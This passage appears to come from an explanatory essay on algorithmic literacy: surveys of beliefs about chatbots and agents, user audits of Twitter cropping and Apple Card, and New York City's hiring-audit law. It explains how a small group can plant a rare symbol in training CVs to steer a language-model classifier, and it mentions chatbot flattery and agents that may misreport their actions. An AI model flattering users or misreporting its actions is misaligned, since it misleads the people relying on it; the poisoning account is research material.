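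Beliefs about chatbots affect who has to answer for their faults. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, about 65 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some may have meant the companies. Taken literally, the idea shifts responsibility from the operator to a program that can't pay a fine or explain itself to a regulator. The opposite belief, that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", was supported by 41.5 per cent. It keeps attention on the humans in charge, but it could lead voters to worry only about misuse and overlook behaviour that arose in training without anyone asking for it.

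### When the chatbot acts

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that answers questions and also carries out tasks, for instance by operating a web browser. Theories that a chatbot looks up its answers are even less help with agents, because the user has to predict what the agent will do.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each participant used either OpenAI's Operator or its rival Manus for two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with 20 minutes per task. Most managed the tasks fairly well and were impressed, but they had little idea what to expect. Some gave the agent only the first step, and it treated that step as the whole job. Others worked hard to write a perfect first prompt. One participant thought that switching off the agent's running commentary might speed it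 up.

Operator asked people to click a button labelled "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides, and then hand back control. One participant thought the agent wanted her to make the slides herself: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." A complaint that the agent refused to work would have misidentified the cause, but the design was confusing. Some people's mental models improved with practice. One, for example, began to treat the agent like an administrative assistant. But what people learned tended to apply only to the task at hand.

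People who work at technology companies don't necessarily have better mental models of chatbots. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises a study of 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to find information. Seventeen described it in terms of search, and only nine mentioned ideas such as language models. Search was a fair description of much of what the tool did, but many participants judged its answers by simple signs such as length and were highly confident in wrong ones. Sixteen wanted more detail about how it reasoned, and 11 of them opened the details it provided.

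Software professionals are warier. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 62.6 per cent of respondents doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported, and people could not always verify those actions by reviewing a record of them. In the same survey, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. That rule limits the damage an agent can do, even when the user does not understand how it works.

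## Whether knowing more changes what people do

The software professionals who would never give an AI agent sensitive data probably know something about agents and act on it. Premise 3 of the argument for literacy is that the wider public would do the same once it understood more. But people can act on knowledge in several ways. Someone who learns how a feed ranks posts might trust it less, change its settings, report a false post, or join others in trying to shift the ranking, but only the last two could help other people.

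Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can show that people who know more behave differently but not that the knowledge is the cause. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign who learns what, and few have done so.

### More concern, less correction

Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about how algorithms choose posts thought social media content less reliable (a correlation of −0.40) and felt they saw a narrower range of views (−0.20). Yet they were less inclined to act against misinformation by commenting to warn others, sharing a counter-argument or reporting the post to the platform (−0.23). Knowledge accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in these intentions.

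The survey was taken at one point in time, so it shows association, not causation. Chung recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, and did not register the analysis in advance. The survey also asked what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do. The heaviest users of social media knew the least, whereas the Facebook users in Champaign who had noticed the filter opened the site far more often than the rest. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds take them for granted.

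Surveys in Chile, also associational, found a similar gap between noticing and acting. *Unpacking the Relationship Between Algorithmic Literacy and Misinformation* (Correa, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2026) used random samples of 1,200 people interviewed face to face and 2,265 urban adults interviewed by telephone. In both, people who were more aware of algorithms thought they came across more misinformation, but awareness was less consistently linked to sharing it. People who think they see a lot of misinformation may not be recognising it accurately, because someone who distrusts everything would give the same answer.

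### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

In four polls reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents expected the people who know AI best to want it most. In the same paper, all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

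When the researchers then measured people's knowledge with factual tests instead of self-ratings, they found the opposite. Students with lower scores were keener to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. Across 27 countries, those with less AI expertise were also more receptive to the technology.

Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who thinks that judging a joke takes a sense of humour will be amazed when a program does it, while someone who knows about pattern matching will be less impressed. When they asked about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were keener instead.

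These findings are also only associations, because the researchers measured literacy and did not try to teach it. The better informed rated AI as more capable and more ethical than others did, and feared its effect on humanity less, so vigilance does not explain their reluctance. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, by contrast, high scorers were more sceptical about AI development. The two studies used different tests and asked about different things, so it is hard to predict whether teaching the public about AI would make voters more or less worried.

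An experiment in *Resistance or compliance?* (2025) does show cause and effect, but it changed what people believed, not what they knew. The researchers had 68 students browse short illustrated items about daily life and films. They told one group that an algorithm had picked the items to suit their habits, and the other that the items appeared at random. Both groups actually saw random items. The students who believed an algorithm had picked the items liked them more and were more eager to see others.

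The paper calls this "compliance", which is a strong word for enjoying what is on the screen. Still, the result challenges the expectation that awareness makes people critical. Hearing that an algorithm is at work can make people more accepting, at least if they think it is working for them. The students were also told something false, and a lesson about what a feed actually rewards, such as comments or time spent looking, might well have a different effect.

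### Settings and habits

In the Facebook follow-up, people reported steering their feeds. The study had no control group, but it remains some of the most direct evidence that learning about an algorithm changes habits. The teenagers and young adults Besharat Mann studied also tried to shape what the algorithm showed them, and they practised "critical ignoring" to avoid posts they didn't want (Wesleyan University, 2026). They searched for more information on what they saw, although the topics had often come from the feed.

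Awareness of algorithms does not seem to drive people away from feeds. In *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025) surveyed 990 American adults and found that those more aware of algorithms reported more passive engagement, which usually means reading and watching. This is an association, and it relies on self-reports. Diaries can get closer to actual behaviour. *Being literate, behaving literate?* (2026) combines a mobile diary with focus groups and a representative survey to compare what German adolescents know with how they behave on social media.

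Changing a habit is also harder when the feed is learning from every response. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform, which tested a "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the increases lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The paper attributes them to users' large appetite for the content that the campaign promoted, which led the recommender to supply more of it.

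This result is causal, although it concerns a campaign rather than literacy. It also suggests that users who watch an irritating video to the end, or open a post to see how bad it is, may be shown more of the same. To avoid this, they don't need to know how the model works, only that it infers their preferences from their behavior.

### Resignation or good sense

Chung proposes that people who know more are less willing to correct misinformation because of "algorithmic cynicism", a feeling that nothing they do will make any difference. The idea comes from research on privacy, in which people say they worry about their data but do little to protect it. Chung did not measure cynicism, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

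Another possibility is that these people are being sensible. In the earlier example of a feed that gives a comment ten times the weight of a like, a user who knows about the weighting will expect a comment saying "this is false" to help a false post spread. The user may decide to say nothing, and on that platform would be right. Some people do reason like this. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, cite research on Twitter users who shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves to avoid boosting them.

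The two explanations predict different behaviour. A resigned person would give up even on steps that work without the platform's help, while a calculating person would stop commenting but might still mute an account or look for other views. Chung's results fit calculation slightly better. People who knew more had weaker intentions to correct others, a step that works only if the platform spreads the correction. But the correlation between knowledge and intentions to seek out opposing views was just −0.08, small enough to be chance. A negative link appeared only in a statistical model that combined all the variables. The survey also grouped public comments with private reports to the platform, so it can't show whether people had given up on one and kept the other.

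The explanations call for different remedies. Chung recommends teaching young people that their actions can shape what they see online, which would help if they are resigned. If they have correctly worked out that commenting spreads the post, encouraging them to act would make matters worse, and the platform would have to change how it counts comments. Chung also calls for stricter regulation of the companies, which makes sense under either explanation.

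### Evading, refusing and protesting

Algorithmic resistance means evading, disrupting or trying to redirect an algorithmic system. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases of people responding to algorithmic harm. It sorts the 169 responses in those cases by how they relate to power. Protecting responses shield people from the harm, usually while they go on using the system. Pressuring responses push the operator to change it. Strengthening responses, such as gathering evidence or finding others in the same position, make it easier to do either. Some responses fit more than one category. The paper does not rate how well any of them worked.

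Evasion usually protects the person who does it and depends on their theory of how the system works. For example, the cameras in Amazon's delivery vans often penalised drivers who had done nothing wrong. Some drivers responded by braking twice at stop signs, once for the camera and again where they could see the junction. This may have kept them out of trouble, but it didn't fix the cameras, and Amazon's records presumably showed the system working well. People can also evade a system only as far as its design allows. Booking.com users who disliked how the site calculated hotel ratings altered the scores they entered, but the site could not produce a rating below 2.5, even for a terrible hotel.

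People often don't need a theory of how a system works to refuse it. Some Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras, and a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University unplugged sensors that had appeared in his office without his consent. They didn't need to know how the software interpreted what it recorded. Uber and Lyft drivers did use a theory when they switched off their apps at agreed times to fake a shortage of drivers and push up fares. Their theory, that fares rise when few drivers are available, was simple but accurate enough for the purpose.

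People can protest with even less knowledge of how an algorithm works. On 5 February 2016, BuzzFeed reported that Twitter was about to introduce a ranked timeline, and users objected under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, the new timeline arrived in the middle of that month as an option alongside the chronological one. The order of events doesn't show whether users won a concession or Twitter had planned to make the new timeline optional all along.

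DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything*, connect backlashes like this with inaccurate ideas about how the systems work and with a mismatch between what designers and users want. Users can want something different from designers even if they misunderstand the system. Instagram users protested against a similar change, and *#RIPINSTAGRAM* sorts their objections into four groups: the power of algorithms, the loss of users' autonomy, commercial interests, and the promotion of whatever is already popular. All four concern who decides and for what purpose, and people can object to that without knowing how the ranking weighs a like.

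Most online protest achieves little, however. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, note that more than 99 per cent of Change.org petitions for better privacy protection never reach the site's "victory" status. They also describe a more successful protest on Reddit, in which 2,278 leaders of online communities shut millions of readers out of large parts of the site and the company agreed to negotiate. Those leaders had influence because they controlled something the company needed.

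### Fans who pool their theories

Pop fans in China have organised on a far larger scale. From 2021 to 2023, Xiao and colleagues followed 43 "core fans" from 12 fan clubs, each of whom helped run clubs with more than 100,000 followers. The core fans compare theories about how a platform ranks songs, videos and topics, test them, and turn the results into instructions. Ordinary fans carry these out, for instance by reposting a hashtag or playing a muted video over and over.

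Very few of the people taking part need to understand the algorithm, because a few dozen organisers work out how it behaves for a crowd that can number in the millions. Oversight could work the same way, as Keil describes scientists relying on what others know.

The fans, though, were trying to raise their idols' rankings by pushing other things down, not to oversee anything. In December 2020 the Chinese platform Weibo gave entertainment its own list of trending topics because fans had repeatedly crowded public news off the main one. In 2023 Melon, a South Korean music service, stopped counting muted plays in its rankings. Both companies responded quickly enough, but to protect their rankings from users rather than to answer a complaint.

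### How many people it takes

Hardt and colleagues worked out how large a group must be to change what a system learns. In their model, a company trains a classifier (a program that assigns each case to a category) on the combined data of all its users. A share of the users, α, agree to alter their data in the same way. If 100 of the 25,000 freelancers on a job platform take part, α is 0.004.

Suppose the 100 want the software to recommend anyone whose profile contains a certain rare symbol for programming jobs. Each of them adds the symbol and lists programming as their skill. Their success rate, S, is the share of all freelancers to whom the trained software would give the programming label if they added the symbol. If the classifier is as accurate as the data allow, then:

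S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

ξ is the share of ordinary profiles that already contain the symbol. Δ measures how far programming trails the most common label among those profiles. If 95 per cent of them have one other label and 5 per cent have programming, Δ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

If one ordinary profile in 10,000 contains the symbol, S is at least 1 − 249 × 0.0001 × 0.90, or about 98 per cent, where 249 is (1 − α) / α = 0.996 / 0.004. S is this high because the symbol appears on the 100 members' profiles and only two or three others, so the software learns almost everything about it from the group.

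| Members, out of 25,000 | Ordinary profiles with the symbol | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 2,100 | 1 in 100 | 90% |

The formula gives a negative number in the fourth row, so it guarantees nothing. The group could still succeed, but about 249 ordinary profiles would also contain the symbol, so the group's 100 would no longer dominate what the software learns about the symbol.

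The researchers tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing platform, using a small dash as the symbol and training a language model more than 2,000 times. When the group could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 CVs used for training. When it could change only the text, it needed about a tenth of the CVs in the target occupation, which was between 1 and 5 per cent of the total. Even then it could not reliably make that occupation the model's first choice. (In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected how the formula treats a classifier's imperfections, which does not affect an example that assumes none.)

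The formula does not include the number of parameters or how the model combines them. The group has to know that the system learns from its members' data, which data it uses, and roughly how rare the group's signal is. This is much less than an accurate understanding of the system's structure, but the first fact is essential. Someone who thinks programmers write the rules by hand, as many people in the Searchlight poll did, would have no reason to try.

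People also need a reason to join. Suppose full success is worth $100 to each freelancer, taking part costs $10 worth of time, and people who stay out still get 80 per cent of the benefit. At a success rate of S, a member gains 100S − 10 and an outsider gains 80S, so joining pays only if the group already succeeds more than half the time. If outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, joining never pays. Correcting misinformation is probably closer to the second case, because everyone gains from a cleaner feed whether or not they helped. This gives Chung's young adults another sensible reason to do nothing. Fans join anyway, partly because they enjoy supporting an idol.

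### Testing the theory

Later simulations support the basic result but make it look more fragile. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a test by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner of a recommender made public by a major music streaming service. They simulated fans who placed one song by a little-known artist at chosen points in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that were about as common in the data.

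Sometimes the group has to be much larger. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a simulation that used data from 85,238 readers to train a book recommender built on a language model. The simulated group succeeded in getting ten less prominent authors recommended to people who would like them. But it included 80 per cent of the readers whose correct recommendations would have featured one of the 30 most popular books, a share that few campaigns could recruit.

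Members also make mistakes. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment in *Sync or Sink* with some members using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 60 per cent. A group that made up 0.25 per cent of the data, with 10 per cent of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice its size with 40 per cent making mistakes.

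The extended formula shows that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose 25 of the 100 freelancers make a mistake. If they add the wrong symbol, the guarantee only falls from 98 to 97 per cent, because the other 75 still mostly determine what the software learns about the right one. If they add the right symbol but forget to change their listed skill, the guarantee can fall to 64 per cent, because they are teaching the software that the symbol goes with other jobs. An organiser would do well to tell members that doing nothing is better than completing only one of the two steps.

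Several groups may also act on the same system. In a simulation in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent when it acted alone to nearly 25 per cent when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. These bounds help groups plan, but they don't stop them from interfering with each other.

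All these methods depend on the company training its model on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over whether this happens. A company can filter out odd data, as Melon did with muted plays, or not retrain at all. A group that tried to teach a chatbot something through conversation would have to wait for a later model.

The company may also control how the group communicates. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than a test on real users, to study a platform that chooses whose posts each person sees. Users want to act in step with others but can't see the whole network. In the model, showing them more posts from the people keenest to act increases collective action, and showing them more from the least keen reduces it. A campaign that recruits through a feed would be vulnerable to this kind of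 control. China's core fans have some protection because they also meet in person to plan, but they still rely on the platforms to reach everyone else.

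## When users find faults and whether anyone has to answer

Weibo and Melon changed their rankings after fans distorted them, but neither company had to explain its ranking to the fans or to anyone acting for them. Premise 4 of the argument for literacy requires that people's actions make operators answer for their systems.

### What it means to answer

In a widely used 2007 definition, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. When an employer screens job applicants with software, the employer is the actor, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or a legislature. A newspaper can judge the employer harshly, but it can't make the employer hand over its records. The consequences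 only have to be possible, so an investigation that clears the employer still holds it to account.

People often mistake transparency, protest or a voluntary fix for accountability. A company that publishes statistics about its software is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody can question the figures or act on them. Protesters judge a company, but it does not have to respond. A company that voluntarily fixes a fault may do more good than a fine would, but it decides what counts as a fault and whether the fix is good enough. In 2020, for example, Google announced that it had fixed a gender bias in its translation software, which had been giving some professions male pronouns and others female ones. In 2021 users found the same bias in other languages.

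### How users audit a system

The translation case comes from Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021). *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* collects 15 cases of users finding harmful behaviour in software during ordinary use. It describes everyday auditing as a four-step process, although many cases stop before the last step. Its main example is Twitter's photo cropping, which cut wide photos down to thumbnails centred on the part that a model predicted people would look at.

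1. **Initiation.** In September 2020 a white user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's thumbnail showed only the white man.
2. **Raising awareness.** He posted about the thumbnail as well, and other users spread the word.
3. **Hypothesising and testing.** He swapped the two faces around and the thumbnail still showed his own. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the thumbnail showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the software liked his red tie, so the user switched the ties, and it chose McConnell again. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.
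4. **Remediation.** After thousands of posts and a good deal of press coverage, Twitter promised to rely less on the model and give users more control over cropping.

Shen and colleagues argue that users can find such harms regardless of how much they know about the algorithm. Users use a system in situations that its testers did not foresee, and they recognise harms that testers from other backgrounds would miss. Twitter had tested its image cropping for bias before launch. Another company's team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

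The 15 cases support this claim only in part. The researchers found them by searching news and social media, so the collection leaves out faults that nobody noticed and complaints that drew no attention. Nine of the 15 also began with a researcher, a programmer, an engineer or a technology entrepreneur. One of them, Latanya Sweeney, noticed that a search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. Anyone could have been startled by that, but Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, went on to compare the advertisements for many names.

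Whether a fault gets public attention also depends on luck. In January 2019, more than a year before the McConnell pictures, a Twitter user pointed out that a thumbnail of two men and two women showed both men's heads and cut off both women's. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the different response, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but don't settle on one.

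### Two complaints and what investigators found

In May 2021 Twitter published its own tests of the cropping model. It had paired photos of different people and counted which one the model favoured. An unbiased model would favour each group half the time. The model departed from that even split by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people and by 8 points in favour of women over men. The gap was 7 points between white and Black women and 2 points between white and Black men.

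The users were therefore right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much weaker than the McConnell pictures suggested. Suppose a model picks the white person in 54 of every 100 pairs. One pair is almost no evidence of bias, since a fair model would pick the white person half the time. With *n* pairs, the margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, so a tester would need about 625 pairs (1/√625 = 0.04) before a four-point gap stood out from chance. Thousands of users can test that many pairs together, but only if they also report the unremarkable results, and on social media they mostly share the shocking ones.

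The evidence for the earlier complaint about women was weaker. Twitter found that the model cropped about three images in 100 away from the person's head, for men and women alike, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. The 2019 thumbnail was real and insulting, but it didn't represent a general pattern. Twitter still concluded that people are better placed than a model to decide how to crop a photo, and it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones. Users got a good result, but no regulator had asked for the change, and Twitter was not accountable to anyone for it.

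In November 2019 the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps, and New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Couples who share their money often have different credit records, for instance because one spouse holds the accounts and the other is only an authorised user. The department did criticise the poor explanations customers had received.

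Apple and its partner bank, Goldman Sachs, were held to account in Bovens's sense, because a regulator questioned them, they had to produce the data, and they could have faced penalties. The regulator cleared them of the main charge. Hansson had noticed a real difference but probably named the wrong cause. It might have been more accurate to complain that the lender gave too little credit to people whose spouses held the family's accounts. That complaint would also have been harder to win, because the legal test was whether the lender treated women worse than men with similar records.

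A year after the regulator's finding, *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) still listed the case as one in which cardholders had uncovered gender bias. If researchers who specialise in such audits can repeat the original accusation, the public is unlikely to remember the correction.

### Noticing a pattern and naming its cause

Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single example can prove from faults that people can prove only by comparing many cases. When Google's photo app labelled a man's Black friends as gorillas, that one case proved a fault, because such a label should never appear. A single example can also prove some chatbot faults, such as the flattery that many ChatGPT users noticed in 2025. But one small credit limit, rejected application or odd thumbnail could have an innocent explanation, so only many cases can show that the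 system treats a group worse.

Whether users can identify the cause of a fault depends largely on what they can change and what they can see. On Booking.com, where no hotel could score below 2.5 out of 10, guests chose the marks and saw the total, so anyone could repeat another guest's test. Users correctly identified the cause, a simple rule about totals. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves.

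Small business owners on the review site Yelp had a much harder problem. From about 2011, many suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they had refused to buy advertising, as they had often seen reviews vanish soon after a sales call. But Yelp's software filtered reviews that looked fake, and other users suggested that the missing reviews came from people with no profile picture, few friends or only one or two reviews. To tell the two explanations apart, the owners would have needed to compare similar reviews of businesses that did and did not advertise. Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful, and report that the case failed for lack of scientific evidence.

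The Yelp owners got far more publicity than the Booking.com guests, although only the guests proved bias. The owners had their livelihoods at stake and could compare experiences on the site's forum, while the guests could communicate only through their hotel reviews. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to which complaints are right. This matters to voters who hear about algorithms mainly from the news.

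Literacy should help most with faults that take a comparison to detect. Someone who has learned that two signals can move together may hold back from accusing a company based on one coincidence. But understanding alone would not have given the Yelp owners the data they needed.

### Tools for testing and reporting

Several groups have tried to make users better auditors. DeVos and colleagues asked 23 people to keep a two-week diary of harmful behaviour they came across in algorithmic systems, and paid them $5 per report, up to $30. They received 160 reports with evidence attached, covering gender, race, age, disability, religion, politics and more. The kinds of prejudice participants had met in their own lives strongly influenced what they looked for. This experience helped them know where to look, but a group will probably overlook faults that none of its members has had reason to fear. The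 researchers tried to recruit widely, but nobody who described themselves as very conservative volunteered.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed tool, an online platform for testing software that generates images. A user types two prompts and sees the results side by side. One participant thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until he saw those for "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. The user then fills in a report describing what they saw, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Other users can discuss and check the report.

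Forty-five students used the platform and filed 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared the results of different prompts. Ten professionals who evaluate such systems reviewed the results and found the reports useful for understanding what people objected to and why. One remarked on how much they could learn just from skimming them. The tool evidently helps people make comparisons that a single user of a feed or a credit card cannot make.

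In the same study, users who looked at more of the platform's example audits reported faults at a higher rate, but many of their reports were variations on the examples. Of the tags naming an affected group, 37 per cent were about race and 32 per cent about gender, even though the platform pointed users to neglected topics. Dozens of reports were hard to interpret. The researchers paid 84 other people to check the reports, and on average about 80 per cent of the checkers could see why the user found the output harmful. In a few cases, most checkers couldn't see a harm that was clear to everyone on the research team. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from users in minorities with few members among the checkers. A company that acted only on reports most checkers endorsed would discard the complaints its own staff were least likely to think of.

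WeAudit gives professionals better information, but it does not oblige them to use it. The professionals described how they might fit such reports into their work, but the study did not follow any report through to a change in a model.

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether members of the public can judge government systems from a description. They gave 110 people up to three of 13 scenarios each, such as a program that ranks applicants for public housing. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and picked the groups it might harm. The researchers compared the answers with their own assessments.

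| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers naming at least one group the researchers expected | 81.5% |
| Average share of the expected groups that people named | 51.6% |
| Answers naming an expected group, for housing | 100% |
| Answers naming an expected group, for evaluating teaching materials | 29.6% |
| Rated risk of software that detects immigration fraud (out of 5) | 4.33 |
| Rated risk of software that manages renewable energy (out of 5) | 3.20 |

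Participants rated systems as riskier when the researchers considered them more dangerous, but the relationship was weak. Each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale raised participants' ratings by 0.14, so the most severe scenario would score only about half a point above the mildest. Participants usually spotted risks to racial minorities, but they named gender in only half of the cases where the researchers thought it mattered, and parents in less than a third.

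The participants were better prepared than the average citizen because the researchers had shown them a video on AI bias and removed anyone who failed a short quiz about it. A worked example featuring a compassionate social worker may also have steered them towards certain concerns. Because they read descriptions of the systems and did not use them, the study measures whether people can foresee who might be harmed, not whether they can find faults in a system. Foreseeing harm would help a city decide what to test before it buys a program.

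### Workers who pooled their pay

Workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, showed that people can produce strong evidence about an algorithm without access to it. Shipt used to pay them $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value, but in 2020 it switched to a formula it did not publish. Some workers thought they were earning less, but nobody could be sure because one person's pay varies with order size, distance and the day.

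Willy Solis, a worker, and Dana Calacci, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up a service where workers could send screenshots of their pay receipts. Because everybody knew the old formula, the service could calculate what each order would have paid before. On a $100 order the old pay was $5 + $7.50 = $12.50, so a worker who now received $11 had lost $1.50. The pooled receipts showed that around 40 per cent of the workers who took part were earning less than before.

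The workers never found out how the new formula worked, but they didn't need to for this purpose because they had a fixed standard to compare it with and enough cases to rule out bad luck. Collecting this evidence is more demanding than the coordinated resistance of fans or freelancers, who only need to push a system in one direction, because it requires accurate records from people who may see no benefit for months. The sample is also biased, since workers who suspect a pay cut are the most likely to send in receipts. The 40 per cent figure is reliable for those who took part but less so for the whole workforce, for which Shipt had records.

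### Alarms and patrols

The next question is who has to act on such evidence. In a 1984 paper, the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek remedies, and it steps in when someone complains.

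McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends effort on conduct nobody minds and misses any violation outside its sample, while an alarm directs attention to what people object to and leaves most of the searching to them. The same reasoning applies to AI, because no regulator could inspect every feed, chatbot and hiring program, but millions of people encounter them every day.

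Fire-alarm oversight works only if people can notice a fault, know where to report it, and expect someone to respond. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind, among others, organised groups with lawyers and a right to information, whereas a job applicant who receives a two-line rejection has neither.

### A law that waits for complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of complaint-driven oversight because it covers hiring and promotion decisions, which matter a great deal to people but which they can hardly ever observe. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software for these decisions must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that software will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's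 Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints.

The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example where 100 men and 100 women apply and the software puts forward 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law.

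Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program but have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. People outside the companies cannot tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. An employer whose website lacks an audit or notice may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, may have sent the notice by email, or may be breaking the law. The paper calls this uncertainty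 "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Job seekers face the same obstacle when they try to complain. The applicant in the earlier example sees no notice and gets a rejection. Even an applicant who knows the law thoroughly and understands machine learning cannot tell from outside whether the employer has done anything wrong. Applicants cannot sue under the law. At the time of publication, the researchers knew of no complaint to the city.

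### What the published audits contain

Employers who did publish audits mostly reported good results. *Null Compliance* found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386. The software may be that fair, but professional auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

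An employer with a bad ratio may prefer to risk a fine over publishing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer when researchers asked why, and it may just have stopped using the software.

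Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applications. Not all such software ranks people, so these figures overstate the gap. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the record a complainant would need to show that a tool was getting worse.

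Most of the 116 audits reported results that satisfied the four-fifths rule. But when Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants whose sex or race the employer had not recorded, they found that the tools could often be breaking it. For example, suppose the software puts forward 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a published ratio of 0.84. That ratio leaves out another 40 applicants who did not state their sex, five of whom the software puts forward. If all 40 are women, the true rate for women is 47 out of 140, or 33.6 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 40 are men, the men's rate falls to 55 out of 140, or 39.3 per cent, which is lower than the women's.

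Ordinary readers also learn very little from the audits. *Null Compliance* found that none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply, and the law doesn't even require them to explain that a lower ratio points to more discrimination. Employers don't have to publish the equivalent figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids the software might unknowingly be judged by a more prejudiced person.

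The law has still had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Publishing their figures may have given a few companies a reason to look at them, even if hardly any applicants read them.

### Testing the alarm

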